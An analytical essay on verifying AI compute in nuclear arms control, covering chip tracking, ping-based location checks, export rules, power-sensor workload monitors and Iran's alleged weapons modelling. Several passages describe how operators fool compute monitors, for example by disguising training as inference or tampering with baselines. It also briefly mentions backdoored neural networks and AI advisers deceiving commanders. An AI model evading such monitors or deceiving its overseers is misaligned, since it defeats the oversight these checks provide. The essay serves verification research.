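The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rated ten ways BIS, exporters or private auditors could check where AI chips go and who uses them. They suggest that the same methods could help verify international agreements on AI.

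Sales records have been rated the least effective way to find a chip's location. Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI chips, sells some directly, but others pass through server builders and a few big distributors to many small resellers around the world. Documents can be forged along the way. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knows what exporters have shipped, but it can't tell from this what is in a building today. Only certain data centres with a special authorisation must keep an inventory log and report twice a year.

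An arms inspector would compare supplier records with the state's declaration. If a manufacturer had delivered 3,000 accelerators to a country that declared 2,000, the inspector would have reason to ask about the other 1,000. But the manufacturer's government would have to agree to share the records, and they would still list a chip in its first buyer's country after it had been smuggled elsewhere.

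Chip smuggling happens on a large scale. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, though the total is uncertain. Carlo Caro's *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) contrasts two statements by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of diversion and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system, one of the company's large AI computers, weighed "nearly two tonnes". On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he did believe computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled. If chips can reach China on that scale despite US efforts to stop them, a few hundred could reach a smaller state's weapons laboratory.

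Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection highly, but it is expensive and takes a lot of staff. Inspectors would check a random sample of serial numbers, and the value of the sample depends on how many chips are missing. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 accelerators and has replaced 100 of them with dummies. If inspectors test 300 at random, their chance of finding at least one dummy is:

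1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If there are only ten dummies, the chance of finding at least one drops to about 26 per cent. A larger sample would raise that chance, but sampling declared chips cannot reveal an undeclared room in another building.

In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers, which were non-working copies with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check everyone's credentials, look for tampered stickers and test whether the equipment works, though a government could stage a much more convincing deception than three men could.

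Cheaper substitutes include live video tours, though an operator can stage these or fake them with AI. Another is to demand at short notice that the owner send back particular chips. Nobody uses this method for export controls yet, but Avellar and Grunewald expect it to be highly effective. It would also work in an arms agreement, provided the chips were then promptly returned to the state.

### Checking location by signal delay

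A chip can also help to show where it is. Satellite navigation is a poor choice for this, because the signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and can be faked, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The favoured method measures delay instead. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so:

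greatest distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres of cable away. Using several landmarks narrows the area further. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but the signal cannot arrive sooner than physics allows. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips.

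The system could be fairly cheap to run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for several dozen landmarks, and describes the software version as feasible in the near term. A hardware version that could resist tampering still needs research.

Locating chips by ping has considerable weaknesses, some of them worse for arms control than for export controls. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to use mobile networks instead, points out that ordinary internet equipment adds unpredictable delays, which the verifier has to allow for. Moving a chip 50 kilometres adds only half a millisecond to the round trip. A ping might therefore show that a chip declared in Malaysia has not gone to China, but it would be hard to tell from a ping whether a chip has been moved from a university to a military laboratory across town.

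Someone with physical access to the chip may also be able to extract its signing key and have another device answer from the right place, according to *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026). The paper proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, but the tests so far are small. Nvidia's own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, is easier to defeat because it is optional and the customer who installs it can remove it.

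The main problem with pinging chips over the internet is that a secret laboratory would disconnect them. If a registered chip stops responding, inspectors have a lead, though the chip may just be broken or in storage. A chip that was never registered, or that came from a manufacturer outside the scheme, would give them no lead. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that pings backed by physical inspections are the best available combination but have "significant shortcomings". Its assessment that the combination would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs seems about right.

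Whether the industry will build the system depends partly on Congress. The Chip Security Act would require, within a year of becoming law, a way of checking whether exported chips have been diverted. The House's annual defence bill included the act on 8 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The semiconductor industry's association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's technical staff told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

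The March text of the act also lets the Commerce Department choose periodic audits instead of pings. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first. An arms agreement should allow visits at short notice, as the Additional Protocol does.

### Rented computers and the November 2026 rule

None of this helps much if the state's engineers use somebody else's chips. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that from 2009 BIS did not consider renting out computing power an export, so a company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could generally still use one in a foreign data centre. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres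 in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments.

Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres already providing such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS also added licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for customers based in the United States. These details come from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

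"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Chips such as the H200 have a TPP below 21,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. Dividing one by the other gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 571 chips

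A data centre can therefore offer these companies at least 571 such chips before the new requirement applies. With that many, the engineers in the previous section could in principle finish their fine-tuning job in eight seconds.

BIS set the threshold with large AI developers in mind, and it may work reasonably well against them. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider can't avoid the rule by splitting a big customer's work between them. But a customer could stay under the limit at several unconnected providers, or rent through a company whose real owner nobody has identified. The rule also gives the IAEA no right to any records. The rule's main value for arms control is that it gives big providers a commercial reason to find out who ultimately owns their customers and how much computing those customers use. A future agreement could draw on that knowledge.

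### What is visible from outside

A state can hide a purchase of computers more easily than a power station. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat that the operator has to remove, so big data centres need rows of cooling units as well as substations, and satellites can photograph both. Harack and colleagues expect outside observation to show broadly what a country has invested in computing and power, but not what the computers are doing.

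A recent project gives an idea of the scale. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI is adding 660,000 AI chips, for a total of 1.44 million, and is building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring them fully online, according to Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*. If the plant serves only the new chips, each one needs about 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment:

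1,200,000 kW ÷ 660,000 ≈ 1.8 kW

If the plant serves all 1.44 million, the figure is about 0.8 kilowatts, so the estimates below are somewhat high. The rack is a recent large Nvidia system that holds 72 accelerators.

| Installation | Accelerators | Power | Could outsiders pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rack | 72 | 130 kW | No |
| Small cluster | 100 | 180 kW | No |
| Medium cluster | 10,000 | 18 MW | Probably, unless it shares a site with heavy industry |
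| SpaceXAI's expansion | 660,000 | 1.2 GW | Yes |

The judgements in the last column are based on power use, not on detection tests. A hundred accelerators draw about as much power as one fast charger for electric cars. A satellite might detect heat from the building that houses them, but bakeries and laundries also give off heat.

An 18-megawatt cluster usually needs its own heavy electrical connection and a lot of outdoor cooling equipment. A government could still hide it next to a smelter, or inside a military base that already uses a lot of power. The electricity company would know, but in many countries it belongs to the government.

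An inventory backed by all these methods would probably miss an undeclared cluster of several hundred accelerators, and it could miss one of a thousand, which would draw under two megawatts. Somewhere between a thousand and ten thousand accelerators, the combination of purchases, power supply and cooling becomes hard to hide. But a hundred accelerators could finish the fine-tuning job in 45 seconds, and missile trajectory work needs only a laptop. Even a perfect list of large data centres would therefore not usefully limit weapons calculations.

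The agreement should therefore require two levels of declaration. Nationwide, the state should declare only sites above about one megawatt, which outsiders have some chance of checking. At the weapons-related institutions named in the agreement's annex, it should declare every accelerator, down to a single card. Inspectors who find an unlisted rack at one of those institutions can then call it a breach without first having to prove what it was used for.

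## Checking what declared computers are used for

When American officials visited exported computers in the 1990s, they could confirm where a machine was but not what it was calculating. An inspector with a perfect list of a state's accelerators would have the same problem. Researchers have worked on technical solutions since 2023, and some designs are quite advanced. But these methods mostly measure the size or type of a computing job, while a clause on weapons work depends on the job's purpose.

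### Methods designed for large AI models

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a system to give governments confidence that nobody is using large numbers of specialised chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. Each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would occasionally save a snapshot of the AI model in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough records to show inspectors how the training led to that snapshot. Governments would also monitor chip sales to prevent anyone from building up a large untracked stock. The system deliberately excludes consumer devices.

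Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asked whether states would ever accept such a system. The strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures, although weaker predecessors had missed secret plants. That record may slightly overstate their success, because it leaves out any violations that went unnoticed. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, states could reduce the cost and secrecy problems of checking AI chips to levels they had already accepted for nuclear weapons. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their nuclear bases were.

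In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) described six layers of checks, based on chip security features, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence. They considered only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Their examples of possible rules include limits on military models. Weapon design is a narrow application, however, and they warned that "small-scale AI may often suffice for narrow applications".

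The other study, by Harack and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how the parts would fit together. Their scheme works roughly like this:

1. The host state's data centre runs its jobs as usual. Special hardware computes a hash of each job's program, data and results. A hash is a short string that reveals nothing about the files, but changing a single character in them would produce a different string.
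2. Inspectors receive the hashes, and the host keeps the files.
3. Later, inspectors choose some of the hashes, and the host sends the matching files to a neutral data centre that the two sides have built and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the files match the hashes, then run the inspectors' tests. The inspectors never see the files, and the host never sees the tests.
5. Only the verdict leaves the building.

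Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort. No rival governments appear to have started building a neutral data centre since then. The researchers were much less optimistic about AI inside mobile weapons such as drones, because a state could change the software after an inspection and almost any detail of the design might help an enemy defeat the weapon. They expected only limited verification for these weapons, even after five years of work.

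Weapons design falls between these two cases. It takes place in buildings full of computers, where the methods work best, but those buildings may belong to institutions with the strongest reasons to keep foreigners out.

### Logs, chips and network taps

Most large shared computers already log who submitted each job, when it started, how many chips it used, and which files it read and wrote. By itself, this log shows only what the operator chose to record. Chips' readings of their own power use and temperature have the same weakness, because the operator's software collects them and could invent them or replay readings from an innocent job (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*).

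Inspectors can make a log harder to falsify by collecting its hash every night. This stops the operator from rewriting entries later, but not from making false entries in the first place. Inspectors could start using logs immediately, which is a great advantage, but logs contain staff names and project titles that a weapons-related institute would dislike handing over. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates on-site inspection as ready for use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The paper cites a four-level scale of assurance for AI audits. Only the top level aims to detect active deception, such as a state hiding weapons work, and the people who devised the scale say that this level is not yet feasible.

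A chip could instead help provide evidence of its own use. Several manufacturers already offer confidential computing, a feature that runs an agreed program on secret data and signs the result, so that an outsider can check which program ran without seeing the data. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. They expect skilled attackers could break current versions. Both sides also have to trust the manufacturer, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Iran would hardly trust an American chip to report on Iranian laboratories, and the United States might not trust a Chinese one.

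Harack and colleagues prefer separate devices, which can be much simpler than an AI chip. Engineers could design and install some of them within months, whereas new chip features would take years to spread. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes one candidate, a network tap that would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world and hash everything that passes in or out. The tap would also rewrite technical fields in the messages where somebody might hide data. A passive splitter in the optical fibre would give the host a copy of whatever went to the inspectors, so the host could confirm that they received only hashes.

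The device is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would prove that nobody had sent undeclared results out through the tapped wires, but it would not stop undeclared work inside the building, and guards would still have to stop people from carrying results out by hand. That may be good enough for checking a company that serves a chatbot to millions of customers, but a weapons group might need only a few pages of results, which an engineer could copy into a notebook.

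### Re-running jobs and proving them mathematically

Long computing jobs usually save checkpoints, which are complete records of their state, so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. For an inspection, the neutral data centre loads a random checkpoint, runs the declared program forward to the next one, and compares the result with what the host saved. Baker and colleagues point out that this works for many physics simulations as well as for AI training. The method can therefore also check many conventional simulations, which use no AI.

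A successful re-run is good evidence that the declared program and data produced the declared result. The host must have saved the checkpoints, and the neutral centre needs similar hardware because different chips can give slightly different answers to the same problem. Someone also has to check for trick programs that load a ready-made answer instead of calculating it. The host has to give the neutral centre everything, including its source code, but the inspectors learn only whether the results match. Researchers have done only limited testing of the technique on AI training.

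Cryptographic proofs would reveal even less. A hash already shows that the host has not swapped a file. A zero-knowledge proof can also show that a particular program turned some secret input into a particular result, without revealing the input. Anyone can check the proof without trusting the host's computer. Programmers already use such proofs for small calculations, notably in cryptocurrencies. Proving a large simulation this way has generally required far more computing than running the simulation itself, so for now the method suits short, specific claims.

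None of these proofs can show that the host did nothing else, since even a perfect proof about one job doesn't cover what other computers were doing. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof, because a state can easily demonstrate that it has something but may need to open a great deal to inspection to show that it doesn't.

### What a power sensor can detect

Inspectors can use their own sensor to avoid relying on software that may report falsely. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power supply of an Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program used only the current to classify the chip's activity as training a model, running a trained model (inference) or something else, and it was right 97 per cent of the time.

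The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways. An improved detector caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, even when it had not seen that disguise before. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, until an extra test raised the figure to at least 98 per cent.

In November, Kimpson (2026) took the opposite approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, training a monitor only on permitted work (here, inference and idling) so that it would flag anything else. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

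Those are impressive results for one chip running one small model. A single alarm is thin evidence for a rate, but if every chip at a site with 1,000 of them behaved the same way, inspectors would receive:

1,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 2,700 false alarms a day

They would have to demand stronger evidence before responding, and might then miss short jobs. The baseline, recorded while the operator runs permitted work, is another weak point. Kimpson found that if the operator ran a little prohibited training during the recording, the monitor could miss later violations. Inspectors can guard against part of this by running known training to see whether the monitor reacts, but that check missed one form of tampering. The experiment also did not include an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to fool the detector.

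One power meter for a whole building would be cheaper. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested the idea on simulated data and found at least 96 per cent of large training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. It detects many accelerators working in step, so it would probably miss a job on just one, which uses less than two kilowatts in a building that may use thousands.

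The energy a computer uses also limits how much work it can have done, because every operation takes some energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how tight that limit is when the operator is trying to cheat. It covers only the amount of computation, not the kind.

In a nuclear agreement, power sensors would probably work best as a kind of seal. If a state promises to leave a supercomputer switched off, or declares that a cluster only runs a hospital's chatbot, a sensor can show that something else is happening. The 75-minute fine-tuning job from the earlier example would stand out within seconds on a chip declared for inference only. On a university cluster declared to train models every day, the sensor would only confirm that training is taking place.

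### The same job with a different purpose

Suppose a fusion laboratory runs a civilian simulation, and a weapons group runs a bomb simulation that it has declared as fusion research. The table shows what an inspector would learn from each method without reading the program or its input files.

| Method | Honest fusion simulation | Weapons simulation declared as fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's log | A fusion job ran on Tuesday | A fusion job ran on Tuesday |
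| Power sensor | Non-AI work | Non-AI work |
| Re-running part of the job | The results match | The results match |
| Cryptographic proof | The declared program produced the result | The declared program produced the result |

The columns are the same because the weapons group declared its program, hours and results accurately and lied only about its purpose. Baker and colleagues distinguish confirming that a declaration is accurate from confirming that the declared work is allowed. Most of the recent technical progress concerns accuracy. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave it to others to determine what is allowed.

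Someone therefore has to examine the content. The input files are often more useful than the program because they describe the object being simulated. A specialist might see immediately that a file has nothing to do with a fusion experiment. But a team that expects inspectors can relabel its files and split the work into pieces that each look innocent. Fine-tuning is harder to check because the resulting model is a large set of numbers, and Harack and colleagues consider fine-tuning nearly impossible to govern fully once copies of a model have spread widely.

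The weapons group could also avoid AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods for AI agreements, leaves consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of its scope. That scope is sensible for a treaty on giant AI models, but it excludes the kinds of computer that people used for weapons calculations for decades.

### How many jobs to check

Even if specialists can judge a job's purpose, they can't read everything. Suppose an institute's log lists 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are prohibited, and inspectors check *n* of them at random. The chance of catching at least one prohibited job is about:

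1 − (1 − *n*/10,000)^20

| Jobs checked | Prohibited jobs that inspectors recognise | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | All | 64% |
| 1,500 | All | 96% |
| 1,500 | Half | 79% |

The last figure comes from replacing *n*/10,000 with 0.15 × 0.5. It holds only if the inspectors' mistakes are independent, so that they have a separate even chance of recognising each prohibited job they check. If one team wrote all 20 jobs and disguised them in the same way, the inspectors would be more likely to recognise all of them or none. If they had an even chance of seeing through the disguise, the probability of catching anything would fall to half of 96 per cent, or 48 per cent.

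Checking 1,500 jobs at one hour each would also occupy a specialist for most of a year. The sample would contain about three prohibited jobs and 1,497 innocent ones. If the specialist wrongly suspected 1 per cent of the innocent jobs, the IAEA would have about 15 false alarms to resolve alongside one or two real discoveries.

Inspectors would be much more likely to find prohibited jobs if they had some idea where to look. If a tip or a purchase record narrowed the search to 1,000 jobs from one department, and all 20 prohibited jobs were among them, checking 500 would make detection almost certain. An hour spent finding out who works with whom could help inspectors more than another hundred random checks.

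An AI model could also read all 10,000 jobs inside the neutral data centre, as Baker and colleagues suggest for finding malicious code. This would remove the need for sampling, but the model could still misjudge what a job was for. A 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 100 wrong accusations, and a disguise that got past the model once might do so 20 times.

All of these figures assume that the prohibited jobs are in the log. If the operator has left them out, inspectors will not find them there even if they check every entry. To catch omissions, inspectors could use compute accounting, which compares the hours in the log with the hours their sensors recorded. This works better for big jobs than for small ones. A cluster of 100 accelerators provides 876,000 chip-hours a year. If 1 per cent of those hours were unexplained, they would be enough for about 7,000 jobs the size of that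 75-minute fine-tuning run.

### Secrets on both sides

Countries that host inspectors have good reason to worry about espionage. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack him, according to a study that Harack and colleagues cite. After the bombing of a university in Tehran this year, Iran's government will see a list of its computer rooms as a security risk, whatever inspectors promise.

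Giving inspectors access to evidence also creates a proliferation risk. Most IAEA staff come from countries without nuclear weapons, and the NPT forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help those countries acquire them. An inspector who brought home a working bomb simulation as evidence would be spreading what the agreement is supposed to control, so more convincing evidence should be shown to fewer people.

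Managed access deals with the first problem and part of the second. In a computer room, the host's technician might sit at the keyboard while inspectors choose which files to open. Covers could hide unrelated screens, and any copies could stay on site in a safe sealed by both sides. Baker and colleagues borrow a similar arrangement from the IAEA, in which inspectors read the logs of their monitoring devices at the site, under the owner's supervision. The owner may also take apart a random sample of the devices to check that they do nothing else. Managed access works if the host mainly wants to protect unrelated secrets, but it is less useful once inspectors have opened a suspicious file and must decide whether it describes a bomb.

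An information barrier is a device or procedure that gives inspectors a yes-or-no answer without showing them the secret data behind it. British, American and Russian laboratories developed such barriers for checking warheads. Chinese scientists say these barriers have a serious flaw, because the electronics are so complicated that each side has to trust the other not to have hidden a back door in them.

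In 2025 a team at the China Institute of Atomic Energy described an alternative that uses AI, according to *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector*, The Star's reprint of a *South China Morning Post* report. The team simulated millions of nuclear components, some with weapons-grade uranium and others with lead or less enriched uranium, and trained a neural network to tell them apart by their neutron patterns. During an inspection, a polythene wall with 400 holes would stand between the warhead and the detector. It would scramble the signal enough to hide the warhead's shape but leave enough information for the network to detect whether the object could sustain a chain reaction. The two sides would write and train the software together, then seal it. They would repeat the test in several random arrangements so that a decoy would have almost no chance of passing every time.

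The Star lists three hurdles for the project: training and testing the AI on sensitive data, convincing China's military that it would not leak secrets, and persuading other countries to use it. The team had cleared only the first. The AI also leaves more of the trust problem unsolved than the scientists suggest. Neural networks are hard to inspect, and Baker and colleagues warn that someone who controls the training data can teach a model to misbehave in chosen cases. Joint training would help, but each side would still need experts who could detect tampering by the other.

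The neutral data centre would be an information barrier for software, but it is hard to decide what test to run inside it. Warhead inspectors can use physics to test whether an object contains the right material in a form that could sustain a chain reaction. For a computer program, they would need a written test for whether it simulates a nuclear explosive. Only weapons specialists could write a good one, and the test itself might reveal what they know. The classifier that Anthropic built with the US nuclear agency is a partial answer, since it could plausibly screen the requests that a laboratory's staff had made to a language model. Nobody has published an equivalent for source code.

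### Whether AI lacks anything to measure

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, argue that this difficulty applies to AI in general. They say arms control succeeds because trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent. Their example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

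The claim is too broad. Gargiulo and Kulp published their power measurements a few months later, and another laboratory with the same chip and probe could repeat them. Re-running a job from a checkpoint is also an objective test, though it measures nothing physical. Harack and colleagues observe that the internet already depends on cryptographic checks that work worldwide.

But Fujimoto and Benz want a more demanding method, one that detects harmful outcomes before they happen. They are thinking mainly of AI systems that advise commanders and might deceive them or escalate a war. A probe that measures electrical current can't predict that. It can't identify a weapons program either, so Fujimoto and Benz are right on the point that matters most for a weapons clause. The neutron measurement worked because the banned missile and the permitted one differed physically in a way the instrument could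 detect. A bomb simulation and a fusion simulation may run on the same chip and draw much the same current, especially if they are the same program with different inputs.

One proposal is to limit and monitor the compute that armed forces use for AI, leaving civilian AI alone. It rests on the hypothesis that more compute brings more risk in military uses, which its proponents say needs testing. The hypothesis may hold for some military AI, but it looks doubtful for weapons design, where one chip can finish a useful job in an afternoon.

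Fujimoto and Benz also compare military AI to biological weapons. The convention that bans those weapons has no formal verification system after decades of talks, because the research has civilian uses and takes place in laboratories all over the world. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify. Harack and colleagues add that great powers accepted the biological convention without verification partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Negotiators could similarly accept weaker checks on a state's computers than on its enrichment plants, because a state that cheats on a computing clause still needs uranium or plutonium. That reasoning holds only while inspectors can account for the material, and they currently can't in Iran.

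## Looking for work that was not declared

The checks described so far start from a computer that inspectors know about, so a state that wanted to hide a weapons simulation would run it on a different one. In Iran, the best-documented case, the IAEA learned of the work from governments that had obtained documents, and nobody discovered it by examining a computer. The agency then spent years trying to confirm the information. Independent researchers have since looked for newer work in scientific journals and in scientists' careers, and AI companies have started to notice weapons work on their own services.

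### Documents and intelligence

In its report of 8 November 2011, the IAEA described computer studies of a nuclear device that Iran had allegedly carried out in 2008 and 2009. Two member states had supplied the information, and the agency had seen results of the calculations. It called the matter "of particular concern" because it saw no clear use for the studies other than a nuclear explosive. One member state also reported that in 2005 a senior official in an Iranian defence research body had asked Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran for help with complex calculations.

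These allegations were part of a much larger file of letters, reports, drawings and videos, which included more than a thousand pages. Many of the pages described a project to fit a new payload into the Shahab 3 missile. The engineers had apparently used commercially available software to model at least 14 successive versions of the payload chamber, so a treaty that banned only specialised weapons software would not have covered this work. The agency could not identify the payload from the software, so it consulted experts from countries that had not supplied the documents. They concluded that only a nuclear warhead fitted the description. In May 2008 Iran agreed that the documents would describe a nuclear weapons programme if they were true, but it said they were forgeries.

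The IAEA judged its information to be "overall, credible". More than ten member states had contributed, and the agency had added satellite images, scientific papers and interviews with people who had taken part. These sources broadly agreed on the techniques, the people and the dates. Iran had already responded with a 117-page assessment, in which it confirmed the names of some people and places but dismissed the allegations. Iran also argued that the agency held only electronic files, which someone could easily have fabricated. The IAEA thought fabrication unlikely, given the amount and complexity of the material.

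That answer is more convincing for the missile project than for the modelling. The thousand pages were mostly about the missile, explosives and uranium processing, whereas the claims about modelling in 2008 and 2009 came from two governments. A critic writing for PBS (2011) complained that the agency constantly used the word "alleged".

Four years later, the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2 December 2015) concluded more definitely that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. It described the calculations as "incomplete and fragmented" and acknowledged that some of the modelling also applied to conventional explosives. It found that Iran's weapons work as a whole had not gone beyond "feasibility and scientific studies" and acquiring some relevant skills. The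 agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

Iran replied that nobody in the country had ever modelled a nuclear explosive. It attributed some of the suspicious publications to one researcher's doctoral work and showed inspectors the thesis. It refused to discuss its modelling of high explosives, saying this was conventional military work. In December 2014 it had told the agency that the documents were "full of mistakes" and accused a particular IAEA member of forging them, according to the Lincoln Daily News. It was still making similar accusations in June 2024, when it dismissed documents about a suspected pilot plant as "false and fabricated", according to the state news agency, IRNA (2024).

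The IAEA also noticed that some passages and figures in published Iranian papers matched the studies that member states had described. The obvious explanation is that the same people wrote both, though a forger who wanted convincing documents would also copy from published papers, and the assessment doesn't address that possibility. The agency is probably right about the modelling, since it had asked one of its main sources where the documents came from and had given Iran several chances to explain. Outsiders can't check much of this because the underlying documents are still secret.

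The agency was also slow to learn of the work. In 2008 its Director General told the Board that, apart from one document, the agency had no information on Iranian physics studies related to a weapon. If the later findings are correct, Iranian scientists were doing such studies that year. The agency published the allegation in 2011 and reached a conclusion in 2015. An agreement meant to give other governments time to respond can't depend on evidence that arrives this late.

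### Published papers

Anyone can search scientific journals for signs of undeclared work, without needing stolen documents. For a 2024 survey, Gorwitz and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, looked through several hundred Iranian academic papers, concentrating on work done after the nuclear deal took effect in 2016. Some of the papers were only three months old. The researchers closely read 157 that discussed technology related to weaponization, especially computer modelling that might be relevant to a weapon. They concluded that Iran was probably violating Section T and was spreading the work across universities to disguise it.

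The 157 Iranian papers are those that met the study's test of relevance, which is a weak test. Finding out whether Iran's output is unusual would require applying the same test to papers from a country such as Brazil or Turkey, which has nuclear engineers but no suspected weapons programme. If a similar share of those papers met the test, the Iranian ones would mean little.

Many of these studies plainly have civil uses. The computer program that appeared most often in the search by Gorwitz and colleagues came from an American weapons laboratory, but they acknowledge that universities across the West use it for civilian work. The papers they cite include studies of explosive welding, which joins metals that are difficult to weld in other ways, and of equipment for making a medical isotope. They found many papers on how materials behave under extreme conditions but few on the metals that matter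 most for a weapon. The IAEA did a smaller search of this kind for its 2011 report. It noted that such studies are common in reactor physics and conventional weapons research, and used them as background to its intelligence.

David Albright, a co-author of the survey, said it was "not obvious" from the papers that the researchers were working on nuclear weapons codes, according to *Researchers*, a Voice of America report (Lipin, 2024). He suspects them because Iranian officials have used academic cover before.

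The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* quotes minutes from the Iranian archive that Israel seized in 2018. In August and September 2003, the leaders of the Amad Plan, Iran's weapons programme at the time, met to decide how to continue on a smaller scale. They divided the work into overt and covert parts. One leader said overt activities were those that "could be explained as part of something else". Another said that one line of research had no innocent explanation and had to stay hidden.

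If the minutes are genuine, they justify Albright's suspicion but also show why searching journals for the programme is a flawed method. Scientists who followed the plan would publish only work that had a good explanation, so a reader would find ambiguous papers whether or not a country had a secret programme.

The survey's argument about supercomputers has a similar weakness. Gorwitz and colleagues report that Simorgh, a supercomputer designed at Amirkabir University in Tehran, runs at 0.56 to 1 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second), and that its successor is meant to be 100 times as powerful. They infer that Iran's computers are at least as good as those the United States had in the late 1980s, when it was still designing new warheads, and add that Iranian scientists could move existing weapons codes onto such machines.

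They are surely right about the hardware. But Simorgh's claimed speed is about that of two or three AI chips like the one in the earlier fine-tuning example, which does 0.4 petaflops. The chip's arithmetic is less precise, which matters for some simulations. Almost any country with a good university now has more computing power than American weapons designers had in the 1980s. A country with that much computing power could run a demanding simulation, but this is true of so many countries that we learn very little about Iran from it.

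Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to the survey. Iran's mission to the United Nations did not respond when Voice of America asked about the research. The US government may have seen something similar. In July 2024 its intelligence agencies told Congress that Iran had "undertaken activities that better position it to produce a nuclear device", and dropped their earlier statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. The agencies did not say what the activities were, and a spokesperson said Iran's leader had not decided to restart the weapons programme.

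Ariel Levite, a former Israeli nuclear official now at the Carnegie Endowment, offered Lipin three explanations for the research. Iran might be warning its enemies, its leaders might have relaxed their ban on nuclear weapons, or enthusiasts might be testing the limits of the ban. Levite guessed it was a mixture of all three. The papers can't show why the research was done, but the reason matters a great deal to a government deciding how to respond.

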